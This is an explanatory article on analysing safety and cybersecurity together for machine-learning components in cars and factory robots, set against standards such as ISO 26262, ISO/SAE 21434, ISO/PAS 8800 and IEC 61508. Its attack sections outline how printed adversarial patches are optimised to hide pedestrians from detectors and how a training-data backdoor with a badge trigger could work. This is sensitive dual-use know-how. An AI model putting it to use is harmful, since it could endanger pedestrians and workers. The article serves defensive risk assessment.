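# Joint Safety and Security Engineering for Machine Learning under Functional Safety Standards

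## Faults, attackers and learned components

Joint safety and security engineering is the practice of analysing accidental failures and deliberate attacks together, in machines that can injure people. The two fields developed separately. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly or failing safely, and its standards deal with worn parts, design mistakes and software bugs. Cybersecurity protects a system against deliberate, unauthorised interference, and its standards deal with intruders. This division fits machine learning poorly, because someone can make a learned component fail dangerously without breaking into anything.

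Automatic braking for pedestrians illustrates the difficulty. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes SMIRK, a research system of this kind that the team built in a simulator and released with its complete safety argument. A radar tracks objects ahead of the car. When the time to collision with one of them falls below four seconds, the software passes the latest camera image to a neural network that detects people. If the network reports a pedestrian, an anomaly detector compares the image with the training data, and a set of rules rejects physically implausible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. The car brakes, at full power, only if the detection passes both checks. SMIRK is deliberately limited to a country road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, and no more than one pedestrian.

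### Functional safety

The International Electrotechnical Commission publishes IEC 61508, the general standard from which several industries derive their own. Its basic guide to the standard (IEC, 2004) illustrates functional safety with an electric motor. A sensor that cuts the power before the windings overheat is an example of functional safety. Heat-resistant insulation protects against the same danger but is not an example, because it does not have to respond to anything.

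The work starts from hazards. *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety* explains a hazard as a state or event in which most of the causes of an accident are already present and perhaps one or two more are needed. Borg and colleagues identified two hazards for SMIRK. The system might miss a pedestrian, which could easily be fatal, though the driver can still brake. Or it might brake for a "ghost" when no pedestrian is in the way, and the driver has no chance to counteract the braking.

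For each hazard, engineers specify what the control system must do and how certain they must be that it will do it. They grade that certainty with an integrity level, called SIL in industry, ASIL in cars and DAL in aviation. In an IEC example, a machine has a rotating blade under a hinged cover. Lifting the cover by 5 mm must stop the blade within one second, and this safety function must meet SIL 2 on a scale from 1 to 4. The level rises with the severity of the possible injury and the frequency of exposure. A higher level requires a lower likelihood of dangerous failure and stricter engineering to achieve it.

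The ILO Encyclopaedia, the International Labour Organization's reference work on occupational safety, distinguishes random hardware failures, such as those caused by wear and tear, from systematic faults, which are errors of specification or design. Engineers cannot predict when a camera chip in the braking system will fail in a given car, but they can estimate the failure rate across many cars, and a spare channel helps. If a programmer got the time-to-collision formula wrong, the failure is systematic and recurs in every car whenever the same conditions come together. A second copy of the code would contain the same error, so engineers rely on reviews, testing and disciplined development instead.

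### Learned components and unfamiliar inputs

SMIRK's pedestrian detector fits this scheme badly because nobody wrote a rule for what a pedestrian looks like. The US standards institute NIST (2025) describes the usual procedure. In the training stage, developers supply labelled examples, and an algorithm adjusts the model to minimise a loss function, which measures how far the model's outputs are from the labels. In the deployment stage, the trained model processes new, unlabelled inputs. SMIRK's examples were simulated camera images with a box around each person. Borg and colleagues scripted 4,928 scenarios with eight human figures, used the images of three figures to develop the detector, and kept the other five for testing. Training produces a large set of numerical weights. A reviewer can read the code that runs them, but won't find in it the mistake that makes the detector miss a person.

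The safety requirements for such a component are therefore statistical. Borg and colleagues require that the detector miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 m. This miss rate is an average, so it has to be defined over a particular set of roads, lighting conditions and pedestrian clothing.

Out-of-distribution inputs differ from the data on which developers trained and tested the model. *Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2022), a brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes a 2020 crash in Taiwan in which a car drove into an overturned truck on a highway. Preliminary studies suggested that the cameras may have mistaken the truck's white roof for an overexposed part of the scene. The crash involved neither a worn-out part nor an attack. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) discusses detectors that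 monitor for such inputs by comparing operating data with training data. SMIRK's anomaly detector is one of these.

Car makers have a separate discipline, called safety of the intended functionality, for hazards that arise even though everything works as designed, for instance because the camera system's perception is not good enough for the situation. Its standard is ISO 21448.

### How an attacker gets in

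An evasion attack manipulates the inputs to a trained model. One example is a printed patch that hides its wearer from a pedestrian detector. A detector of the YOLO family, the kind SMIRK uses, proposes many overlapping boxes for an image and gives each a confidence score. The software discards boxes with low scores and then deletes duplicates among the rest. The attacker takes a detector of this general type, pastes a patch of arbitrary pixels onto the people in a set of photographs, and computes how each pixel should change to lower the scores. After many rounds, the scores of the boxes around the people fall below the threshold, and the attacker prints the patch. Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, also vary brightness, noise, rotation and perspective at random while computing the patch, so that it still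 works after printing and in different light.

According to the survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023), Thys and colleagues had already hidden people from a YOLO detector with patches printed on paper.

The seriousness of such a result depends on the threat model, a description of what the attacker knows, can change and wants. NIST distinguishes white-box attackers, who have full knowledge of the system, from black-box attackers, who have little or none. Testers assume a white-box attacker to test the worst case, although this assumption is often unrealistic. Yan and colleagues assumed a black-box attacker, optimising patches against one detector and testing them on others. The standard detection score fell from 100 to below 45 in every pairing of eight detectors, so an attacker may not need to obtain the model in the car.

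A pedestrian wearing a patch that hides them from a vehicle's detector risks being run over, so the wearer is probably not the attacker. A more plausible attacker sticks the pattern on a stranger's backpack or hands out printed T-shirts. A human driver who is paying attention can still see the wearer.

Poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker alters the training data or a model that the developers take from a supplier. The most troublesome result is a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger chosen by the attacker is present. For example, an attacker might add pictures of people wearing a particular orange badge to the training data, without the bounding boxes that mark people. A detector trained on that data could miss anyone wearing the badge while finding everybody else as reliably as before. Tests on ordinary images would not reveal the backdoor, because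 those images don't contain the badge.

The JRC brief describes how an attacker could inject corrupted data into the channel between vehicles and their manufacturer, and how over-the-air updates would then spread the altered model on a large scale. Ullrich and colleagues point out that fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a general model to a specific task, changes the weights and so makes earlier validation obsolete. A car maker that fine-tunes a bought-in model therefore cannot simply rely on the supplier's safety evidence.

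### Average case and worst case

Safety engineers judge a risk by how severe the harm would be and how often it would occur. Security standards replace frequency with attack feasibility, a rating of how easy an attack is to carry out.

The system processes ten images a second and is allowed to miss 7% of pedestrians within 50 m. If misses were independent from one image to the next, the probability of five in a row would be 0.07⁵, or about 1.7 in a million. Even without an attack they are not quite independent, since the same person stands in the same light, and Borg and colleagues add a separate requirement for runs of five images. But if an attacker causes the misses with a patch on a pedestrian's chest, the patch appears in every image, so the misses are no longer a matter of chance and the calculation does not apply.

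In symbols, let $f$ be the model, $x$ an image from the ordinary distribution $D$, $y$ the right answer, and $\ell$ a loss that equals 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a right one. Let $\Delta$ be the set of changes that the threat model allows. Then

$$\text{nominal error}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\left[\ell(f(x),y)\right]$$

$$\text{adversarial error}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ell(f(x+\delta),y)\right]$$

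Nominal accuracy is one minus the first quantity, and adversarial robustness is one minus the second. The two quantities differ only in the "max", which means that the attacker chooses the worst permitted change for each image. A test that samples from $D$, however large, estimates only the first quantity. Experiments with printed patches usually underestimate the second, because a printed patch is one fixed $\delta$ that has to work on all images. Its success rate therefore gives only a lower bound on the adversarial error.

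Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, measured how much the two cases can differ. They objected to the standard detection score, which Yan and colleagues use, because it drops even when the detector splits one person into several boxes or boxes only the upper body. A car would still stop after either error. So they counted an attack as successful only if at least one person in the image had no box touching them. On the detector for which they had optimised the patch, it succeeded in 71% of images, against 16% for a patch of random noise. On two other detectors, the optimised patch succeeded in 50% and 31% of images, against 17% and 18% for noise, so knowledge of the target evidently matters a good deal.

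Attackers also improve, so a component can become more vulnerable without changing. In the same comparison, the older patch design by Thys and colleagues succeeded in only 22% of images, barely better than noise, while the 2025 design reached 71% on the same detector. A bearing's wear rate, by contrast, does not rise when someone publishes a better method.

An attack that works once can be used again on every car that runs the same model. Safety engineers like to back up one channel with another because independent channels seldom fail together. A printed adversarial patch that fools more than one detector undermines that reasoning for two cameras with different networks, though a radar does not respond to a printed pattern.

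Cao and colleagues then tested their patch outdoors. They printed it on A4 paper, fixed it to a pedestrian's chest, and filmed with a phone from a car approaching at about 7 km/h. When the pedestrian held a blank sheet, the detector found them with confidence above 0.9. With the patch, one research detector missed the pedestrian for 69 consecutive frames, or 2.3 seconds, over roughly the last 4 m before contact. Earlier patches prevented detection for at most 0.4 seconds under the same conditions.

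The detector in this experiment was not connected to any brakes. At 7 km/h, SMIRK's four-second threshold is equivalent to nearly 8 m, so a system that detected the person at that distance might already have started to brake. The measured physical trials by Yan and colleagues were even less like road conditions, because they placed the camera 0.5 to 1.5 m from the wearer, which suits a surveillance camera in a corridor. Both experiments show that paper can defeat a detector, but they don't establish whether it can defeat a car's complete braking system.

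### Who owns the sticker

If a sticker hides a pedestrian from the braking system and the car fails to stop, a functional safety engineer finds no broken part or coding error and may reasonably pass the case to colleagues who handle the intended functionality. Borg and colleagues read the standard for safety of the intended functionality as covering reasonably foreseeable misuse but excluding hostile attacks, so they gave security a low priority in SMIRK and left it out of the safety argument.

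A security engineer also has grounds to decline, because nobody entered a network or stole a key. In 2021, Dede, Naydenov and colleagues observed in *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving* that the field has traditionally treated vehicle cybersecurity as the security of digital systems, whereas attacks of this kind may not need access to the vehicle's internals. That leaves the machine-learning team, whose detector still meets its 7% requirement on the test data.

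Safety and security publications each exclude some of the other field's concerns. IEC states in its 2004 guide that IEC 61508, then in its first edition, did not cover precautions against unauthorised persons who might impair functional safety. NIST excludes ordinary inaccuracy from the scope of its catalogue of attacks.

The cause of a failure triggered by an adversarial patch seems to fit the existing definition of a systematic fault. The ILO Encyclopaedia includes design errors triggered by a particular combination of inputs, and a patch is such a combination. The gap is still more than a matter of labels, because engineers usually remedy a systematic fault by finding the error and correcting it, and here they have no faulty line of code to correct.

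SMIRK's requirements, read literally, cover a pedestrian with an adversarial sticker on the chest, but its verification evidence does not. Borg and colleagues require the detector to identify pedestrians "irrespective of their appearance", yet their verification images contain three human figures: a woman in business clothes, a child and a construction worker. The anomaly detector cannot catch a pedestrian the network misses, because it examines an image only after the network has reported one. It therefore guards only against ghost braking.

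No single kind of evidence settles this gap. Standards and laws establish what a manufacturer must do, but many of the standards are behind a paywall, and some clauses are freely available only in an official preview or a paper that reports them. A mathematical proof covers every attack within its assumptions, which may not include physical attacks such as stickers. Laboratory experiments measure one attack on one model. Tests on real vehicles also include the brakes and other sensors, but usually cover only a handful of cars. An incident proves that something can happen outside a laboratory, but not how often. Surveys record what practitioners report about their own work. A worked safety analysis shows that engineers can carry out a method, but further evidence is needed to show that the method makes the car safer.

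## What the automotive standards require

Four documents cover the safety and security of a car's electronics. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, ISO 21448 with systems that work as designed but not well enough, and ISO/SAE 21434 with cyberattacks. The newest, ISO/PAS 8800, deals with AI components. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), a preliminary document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard.

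All four standards are voluntary, and ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), the text of ISO/SAE 21434, includes a notice that its use is voluntary. The law is stricter about security. In the EU, Japan and South Korea, cybersecurity is part of vehicle type approval under UN Regulation No. 155, according to Wooderson, Ward and Nakanishi's *The Interaction between "Artificial Intelligence" and "the Safety and Security of Cyber Physical Systems"* (2025). These texts establish what a manufacturer has to do to claim conformity or win approval, but they are not evidence that manufacturers do it or that it works.

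### How a hazard gets its ASIL

The hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) in ISO 26262 begins with an "item", a system that performs a function at the level of the whole vehicle, such as emergency braking. Engineers list the ways in which the function can go wrong, combine each with a driving situation, and rate the combination on three scales:

- Severity, from S0 to S3, is how badly someone could be hurt.
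- Exposure, from E0 to E4, is how often the car is in that situation.
- Controllability, from C0 to C3, is how hard it would be for the driver or another person to prevent the harm.

A table in the standard converts the three ratings into an integrity level. If none of the ratings is zero, the table gives the same result as adding them. A sum of 10 means ASIL D, the strictest level; 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough.

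Engineers analysing a braking system like SMIRK might rate a missed pedestrian S3 because it could be fatal, E3 because people walk along country roads fairly often, and C2 because most drivers would brake in time themselves. The ratings add up to 8, so the goal of not missing pedestrians gets ASIL B. In a car without a driver, C2 becomes C3 and the goal gets ASIL C.

None of the three ratings depends on why the detector missed the pedestrian. Exposure is how often the situation occurs, regardless of how often the detector fails. An adversarial patch therefore doesn't change the ASIL, and engineers can assign the ASIL without estimating how many attackers there are.

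*Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems* (Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025) states that ISO 26262 prescribes software development and verification methods, such as coding guidelines, static analysis and fault injection, but does not address the failure modes of AI models themselves. Moving a pedestrian detector from ASIL B to the stricter ASIL D could therefore result in better-reviewed code around a network that is as easy to fool as before.

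### How an attack gets its risk value

The threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) in ISO/SAE 21434 starts from an asset, which is anything whose compromise could cause damage. Here the asset is the detector's output, and the property to protect is its integrity. The damage scenario is an adverse consequence for a road user, in this case the car hitting a pedestrian. The threat scenario is the potential cause, a pattern in the scene that makes the detector miss a person. The attack path is the sequence of actions that brings this about. In this example, an attacker computes a patch, prints it and sticks it on the backpack of a stranger, who then walks along the road.

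Engineers then rate the impact of the damage scenario as severe, major, moderate or negligible, and the feasibility of the attack path as high, medium, low or very low. Together, the two ratings give a risk value from 1 to 5, and the team decides whether to avoid, reduce, share (with an insurer, for instance) or retain the risk.

These definitions don't require a break-in. ISO/SAE define an attack path as a "set of deliberate actions", and sticking paper on a backpack is a deliberate action. They define a weakness as a defect or characteristic that can lead to undesirable behaviour, which describes a detector's susceptibility to patches fairly well. A security engineer who excludes the sticker because nobody entered a network is therefore following the custom of the field, but the standard's wording doesn't support the exclusion. However, the standard's examples of weaknesses are missing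 requirements, flawed protocols, implementation defects, misuse and outdated cryptography, which don't prompt anyone to think of stickers.

Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) read the standard this way in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*. They applied a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) to a sticker that makes a network classify a vehicle as empty road. They rated the impact high, and they rated the feasibility medium because the attacker needs to get close. They rated the overall risk high.

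### Scoring a printed patch

Rating an attack's feasibility as "medium" is a judgement, and the standard offers a more explicit way to make it. Points are added up for five factors taken from a method for evaluating the security of IT products. An annex gives example points for each factor, with more points for a harder attack. A total of up to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

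The table below scores two attackers who want to hide a pedestrian with a printed patch. One follows a published method and computes the patch on a freely available detector. The other works from scratch and needs confidential details of the car's detector. The categories assigned to each attacker are estimates.

| Factor | What it measures | Published method | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Time to prepare and carry out the attack | Up to a week: 1 | Up to six months: 17 |
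| Expertise | Skill the attacker needs | Proficient: 3 | Expert: 6 |
| Knowledge | How secret the necessary information is | Public: 0 | Confidential: 7 |
| Window of opportunity | Access to the target | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Tools the attacker needs | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | | 5, high | 31, very low |

For a severe impact, the example matrix in the standard gives the first attacker a risk value of 5 and the second a risk value of 2, even though the paper on the backpack could be identical. The difference depends on whether somebody has already done the research and published it, so a car's rating can jump without any change to the car. ISO/SAE 21434 allows for this in its clause on continual activities, under which a manufacturer keeps collecting information about new attacks and reassessing the risk after the car goes on sale.

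Two of the factors, window of opportunity and equipment, fit a patch poorly. Engineers usually understand the window of opportunity as access to the vehicle, meaning how long an attacker can spend near it or whether a remote connection is always open. An attacker using a patch needs access to a pavement instead, and every car that passes is a target. The equipment factor hardly distinguishes one patch attack from another, since a patch needs only a rented graphics processor and a printer.

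A bigger omission is reliability. The standard defines attack feasibility as the ease of *successfully* carrying out an attack, but none of the five factors accounts for how often an attack succeeds. A stolen cryptographic key either works or doesn't, and attackers can usually check it before they use it, whereas a patch works only some of the time. Cao and colleagues found that a patch's success rate depends heavily on the detector. An analyst could convert a low success rate into extra preparation time, but the standard's example tables contain no rule for doing so.

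The standard also permits simpler methods, including one that rates feasibility by attack vector alone and gives nearly the opposite answer. It rates network attacks as highly feasible and attacks that require physical presence as having very low feasibility. This reasoning suits an attack that involves unscrewing a control unit. A patch fits none of the categories well, because it touches no part of the vehicle, but "physical" is the nearest. The first attacker's risk value then falls from 5 to 2 with no change in the attack. Two car makers could both follow the standard and analyse the same patch, yet one could find a risk that requires action and the other a risk that it may reasonably retain.

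### Where the two analyses meet

The safety and security standards overlap in how they rate severity. The impact ratings in ISO/SAE 21434 derive from ISO 26262, as *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) notes, and the security standard's only normative reference is Part 3 of ISO 26262, which contains the HARA. If a safety engineer has rated a missed pedestrian S3, a security engineer can enter that rating directly as "severe".

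After that, the procedures differ in both their inputs and their results. The HARA also rates exposure and controllability, which are not part of the definition of cybersecurity risk. That definition combines impact with attack feasibility, which the HARA does not rate. The HARA's result, an ASIL, attaches to a safety goal and sets how rigorously engineers must pursue it. A cybersecurity risk value is instead used to decide how to treat the risk, and the team may retain the risk if it records a justification.

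Both teams can therefore follow their own procedures without making the detector any harder to fool. The security team rates the patch by attack vector, gets a 2 and retains the risk. The safety team assigns ASIL C to the same collision but leaves attacks to the security team.

Since 2018, ISO 26262 has required organisations to maintain effective communication channels between functional safety, cybersecurity and related disciplines, and an informative annex suggests what they might exchange. Under requirement RQ-05-05 of ISO/SAE 21434, organisations must likewise identify the disciplines that interact with cybersecurity and set up channels to coordinate "the exchange of relevant information". Examples include threat scenarios and hazards, cybersecurity goals and safety goals, and security requirements that conflict with safety requirements.

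Both provisions require a communication channel between safety and security, but they give only examples of what should be communicated. Neither requires anyone to compare the list of hazards with the list of retained risks, so a company could satisfy both with a monthly meeting that never covers sticker attacks.

ISO 21448 is the natural standard for a detector that works as designed and still misses people, but it excludes attacks and "feature abuse", meaning deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use. Whether the standard covers a failure therefore depends on intent. A fashionable clothing print that happens to confuse the detector is a triggering condition that engineers must address under ISO 21448, but the same print is out of scope if someone designed it to confuse the detector.

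That distinction matters less in engineering than in the standards, because the network receives the same pixels either way. A team that tested its detector against a wide range of clothing would cover some adversarial prints by accident. But because the team would be sampling ordinary prints, it could miss the worst-case print that an attacker would search for.

### Rules for approval and for self-driving cars

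UN Regulation No. 155 has more force than these standards because, in countries that apply it, a manufacturer cannot sell a new vehicle type without approval. The manufacturer must operate a cybersecurity management system and assess the risks to each vehicle type, including every threat in the regulation's Annex 5 and any other relevant risk.

Most of the annex concerns servers, communication channels, software updates and stored data. The entry closest to an adversarial patch covers manipulation of the information that a sensor collects, such as using a magnet to interfere with a gearbox sensor. So the regulation does include an attack that leaves the software intact. The mitigation listed for this group of threats is to prevent and detect unauthorised access, which can protect a gearbox but can't stop a stranger from carrying a patch on a backpack. An adversarial patch would most naturally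 count as another relevant risk, which would be considered only if the manufacturer or the approval authority thought of it.

Documents written for automated driving link safety and security more closely. ISO/TS 5083 describes how to develop and validate cars that drive themselves under some conditions. While it was still a draft, Barnaby Simkin said in a presentation that it outlined cybersecurity considerations at every step. PlaxidityX's *New ISO/TS 5083 Safety Standard Highlights Linkage between Cybersecurity and Functional Safety* goes further and reports that safety arguments need support from a rigorous TARA. PlaxidityX sells software that automates the TARA, so its reading deserves some caution.

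UL 4600, an American standard for the safety case of autonomous vehicles, addresses adversarial vulnerability most directly of the group. Pavlitska and colleagues report that it explicitly identifies this vulnerability as a problem of neural networks and requires rigorous justification of safety claims. They found no explicit mention of neural networks in ISO 26262 or ISO 21448. A developer following UL 4600 must therefore discuss adversarial inputs in the safety argument. The standard sets no minimum level of robustness for the detector, and type approval does not require compliance with it.

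### What ISO/PAS 8800 requires

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends car safety engineering to AI, so one would expect it to cover the sticker attack. ISO sells the clauses, but the free preview contains the contents list, the introduction and a table of related publications. The table lists ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 but omits the cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434.

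The omission proves little, because the table's title limits it to publications on AI safety and a document can discuss attacks without listing the security standard in its introduction. The stated scope is more informative. According to ISO, the specification addresses undesired behaviour of the vehicle due to "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors" of AI elements. An attacker could cause an output insufficiency, but the scope text doesn't mention attackers.

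The headings in a 2024 ISO draft of ISO/PAS 8800 do not mention adversarial inputs. Its annexes have sections on robust learning, data augmentation and out-of-distribution data. Researchers use some of these techniques against adversarial inputs, but the headings present them as general measures. By contrast, ISO/IEC TR 5469, a cross-industry report on which ISO/PAS 8800 draws, has a section on "adversarial and intentional malicious inputs", according to the contents list in iTeh's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. Shortly before ISO/PAS 8800 appeared, Ullrich and colleagues judged that AI safety standards for cars lagged behind general AI standards, though in their awareness of data and the life cycle rather than in security.

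Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, reports some of the binding requirements and applies them to a stop-sign detector. Hawkins derives requirements for the network from a permissible number of missed signs per 1,000 miles of driving and from the car's speed and braking distance. The network must correctly detect a stop sign in 95% of frames in which one is within 80 metres, and it must place the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

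A detector can meet the first of these requirements even if a sticker makes it miss one sign every time. Suppose 100 signs each appear in the same number of frames, and the detector succeeds in 97% of frames. If an attacker puts a sticker on one sign so that the detector never recognises it, the overall rate falls to about 96%. That still meets the requirement, but every car with that detector may drive through the junction where the sign stands. The budget of misses per 1,000 miles has the same defect, because it is based on the assumption that misses are spread across the road network.

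The procedure can handle an attack such as the sticker once someone has listed it as a triggering condition. As Hawkins reports the text, each refined AI safety requirement must trace back either to a requirement on the whole system, an assumption or a critical scenario, or to the root causes and triggering conditions of insufficiencies. Engineers could therefore list "sticker on sign" as a triggering condition and write a requirement for it. If the detector failed to meet that requirement, they would have to report the shortfall to the team responsible for the whole vehicle, who could add a map of known stop signs as a backup.

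People who work with ISO/PAS 8800 differ on how broadly to interpret its concept of robustness. Scholz and colleagues, from the chip maker Infineon and the research institute Fraunhofer IKS, describe robustness as acceptable performance despite noisy inputs, a variable environment and operational disturbances, and don't mention attackers. Pavlitska and colleagues count adversarial vulnerability as a lack of robustness, and say the specification recommends redundancy, robustness testing and data augmentation. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) bases its method on the specification's properties for datasets, such as completeness and independence, but leaves protection against adversarial attacks and unauthorised changes to future research. *Understanding ISO/PAS 8800 in Vehicle Safety Systems*, a trade guide from Automotive IQ, says the specification addresses cybersecurity but cites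 no clause to support this.

ISO/PAS 8800 probably requires robustness in general and leaves attacks to the security standard, but the public text is not enough to confirm this. Checking requires the paid clauses on deriving requirements and on safety analysis, and the annex on safety-related properties. A sentence or two there on adversarial inputs would change this conclusion.

### Revisions under way

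ISO has decided to replace ISO/PAS 8800, which it marked for revision in February 2026. A plan to reissue it as a specification in parts ended in March, and ISO has since registered two full International Standards in its place. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026) will define concepts, and ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026) will set general requirements. Both scopes use the term "AI errors", where the 2024 text listed insufficiencies, systematic errors and hardware errors. The broader wording could cover errors that an attacker provokes, but it doesn't require the drafters to address them. In June 2026 the committee also began a technical report, DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* (2026), which could define a measure of adversarial robustness.

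On the security side, the draft ISO/SAE PAS 8475 expands on cybersecurity assurance levels (CALs), which grade how thoroughly engineers must carry out security work, much as ASILs do for safety. GlobalPlatform's *Overview of ISO PAS 8475* (2025) reports that the draft reduces them to three: basic, intermediate and advanced. The committee had aimed to publish in early 2026, but DIN's *Road vehicles* (2026) still listed a draft in July.

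Some of the resemblance between CALs and ASILs is deliberate. Wooderson's *Cybersecurity Assurance Levels Supporting ISO/SAE 21434 Objectives* (2025) proposes that security assessors at the highest CAL be as independent as safety assessors already must be at ASIL D, where the assessor is independent of the responsible department in management, resources and release authority. But a CAL depends on impact and attack vector, so an attack that uses a sticker might get a lower level than a remote intrusion that causes the same injury.

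PAS 8475 also introduces targeted attack feasibility, the feasibility rating an attack should have once the defences are in place. A car maker could tell a supplier that hiding a pedestrian from the detector must have very low feasibility. This is the closest any of these documents comes to a robustness requirement. It will have limited force, since Wooderson, in *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477* (2025), expected it to appear only in an informative annex. The rating would also be hard to verify. A supplier can argue that a longer cryptographic key adds years to an attack, but there is no accepted way to convert a gain in adversarial robustness into the extra time or skill an attacker would need.

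ISO/SAE TR 8477 provides guidance on verification, and in December 2025 it was about to go to ballot as a draft. Wooderson describes the existing requirements in ISO/SAE 21434 as very high-level. TR 8477 will be informative only, but its contents are due to move into the second edition of ISO/SAE 21434. In *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434*, Krzeszewski (2025) expected work on that edition to start in 2026 and take at least three years, with no change of scope. The plans include at least two worked TARA examples, one of which could feature a camera and a sticker.

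### Separate disciplines or one

The best reason to keep safety and security separate is that their ratings change at different rates. Severity, exposure and controllability change slowly, so an ASIL can last for the life of a model. Attack feasibility can go from very low to high when somebody publishes a method. If engineers combined the ratings, they would have to reopen the safety analysis with every new paper on attacks. Wooderson and colleagues say attackers have an advantage because they have the vehicle's whole operational life to work in, while the manufacturer has limited time before sign-off. A discipline based on monitoring and updates is better suited to this imbalance than one based on a finished safety case.

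Separate teams also expose conflicts between safety and security. Suppose the security team proposes discarding camera images that appear to contain an adversarial patch. A safety engineer will object because each false alarm would leave the braking system without an image. A single team under time pressure might make the decision without noticing the trade-off.

The argument for merging safety and security analysis is that both address the same weakness in the machine learning component. Pavlitska and colleagues point out that sensitivity to small perturbations causes accidental failures and also makes attacks possible. Both analyses lead to robust training, redundancy and plausibility checks. Doing them separately therefore doubles the work or leaves the weakness covered by neither. The British code of practice PAS 11281 is devoted to the effect of security on safety, and en-standard.eu's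 *Connected Automotive Ecosystems* (2026) lists a new edition from April 2026, so one document can at least feasibly cover both fields.

The case for separating safety and security seems weaker for a learned detector than for an ordinary control unit, because the division depends on knowing whether an attacker caused a failure, and the detector's output doesn't reveal that. Fully merging the two still looks unnecessary. Much of the gap would close under a narrower rule that no team may retain a cybersecurity risk that leads to a hazard with an ASIL unless the safety team has accepted it in the safety case. ISO/SAE 21434 and ISO 26262 already require the channel for such a decision. The safety team would then need evidence of how the detector behaves under attack, but an ASIL provides no scale for judging that evidence.

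## What the industrial automation standards require

Factories and process plants mostly use IEC 61508, or a standard derived from it, for functional safety. They use a separate series, IEC 62443, for the cybersecurity of their control systems.

Suppose a robot arm moves heavy parts inside a fenced cell with one open side, where workers deliver pallets. A camera above the cell films the floor, a neural network checks each image for people, and a safety controller stops the arm when the network detects one. The usual safeguard is a light curtain, which stops the machine when anything interrupts its row of infrared beams. The camera system is more flexible because it can distinguish a person from a pallet. Assume the hazard analysis assigned SIL 2 to the stop function.

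### IEC 61508 and malevolent action

The second edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, added attacks to the hazard analysis, and *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* collects the relevant clauses. Engineers must determine a machine's hazards under all reasonably foreseeable circumstances, including "malevolent or unauthorised action". If they find that such an action is reasonably foreseeable and amounts to a security threat, they should carry out a security threats analysis. If that analysis identifies threats, they should carry out a vulnerability analysis and use it to specify security requirements. The notes refer them to IEC 62443 for the methods.

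IEC standards use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Considering attackers is required, but both follow-up analyses are only recommended. A manufacturer could therefore record that sabotage of the robot cell is foreseeable, skip the threat analysis, and still meet every requirement in these clauses. The same collection of clauses ends with the judgement that IEC 61508 requires no specific action to improve cybersecurity. IEC 61511, the version for process plants such as refineries, is stricter. It requires a security risk assessment and a design that can withstand the risks the assessment identifies.

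The hazard analysis in IEC 61508 still goes further than the one in ISO 26262, in which engineers rate a hazard without asking what causes it. An engineer applying IEC 61508 to the robot cell has to ask whether it is "reasonably foreseeable" that someone might deliberately defeat the camera. Network intrusion has clearly been foreseeable at least since 2017, when the Triton malware attacked a plant's safety controllers. A printed pattern that hides a worker from the camera is harder to judge, because the engineer must decide whether published experiments make the attack foreseeable in a factory.

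A third edition is nearly finished but not yet published. The final vote on Part 1 closed on 13 November 2026, according to the catalogue entry for IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026). The scope of Part 1 limits security requirements to the hazard and risk analysis and leaves the rest to IEC 62443 and other documents. IEC uses almost the same wording for Part 2, which covers hardware.

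The division of labour has changed little in the 2025 draft of Part 1. IEC requires engineers to consider malevolent actions in the hazard analysis but, as in the first edition, excludes precautions against unauthorised persons. It also describes measures against any reasonably foreseeable cybersecurity risk as "essential" in all relevant phases of the life cycle. The 2026 summary of the scope omits that statement, though the full text may still contain it.

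The draft also sorts AI software into three technology classes. Engineers can develop Class I software under the existing safety standards. Class II software also needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. For Class III, nobody knows of sufficient methods. The draft on its own applies to Class I. It applies to Class II together with requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440, which is still in preparation, and does not provide for Class III. The robot cell's person detector is Class II at best.

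### Zones, conduits and security levels

Under IEC 62443, engineers first draw a boundary around the system and estimate the worst consequences of an attack on it. They then divide the system into zones, which are groups of equipment with common security requirements, and conduits, which are the communication channels between zones. They must either give safety-related equipment its own zone or treat any zone it shares with other equipment as safety-related.

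Each zone and conduit then receives a security level, according to the attacker it has to withstand:

- Level 1 protects against casual or accidental violations.
- Level 2 protects against deliberate attackers with simple means, few resources, general skills and low motivation.
- Level 3 protects against attackers with sophisticated means, moderate resources, moderate motivation and skills specific to industrial control systems.
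- Level 4 protects against attackers with the same skills, extensive resources and high motivation.

A zone's target level is the security level it needs. A product's capability level is the level it can support when properly configured, and the achieved level is what the finished installation provides. A plant owner might set a target of 3 for the robot cell, buy a safety controller with a capability of 3, and then find that the achieved level is only 1 because the installers left a default password in place. The owner would have to change the password or add other protection.

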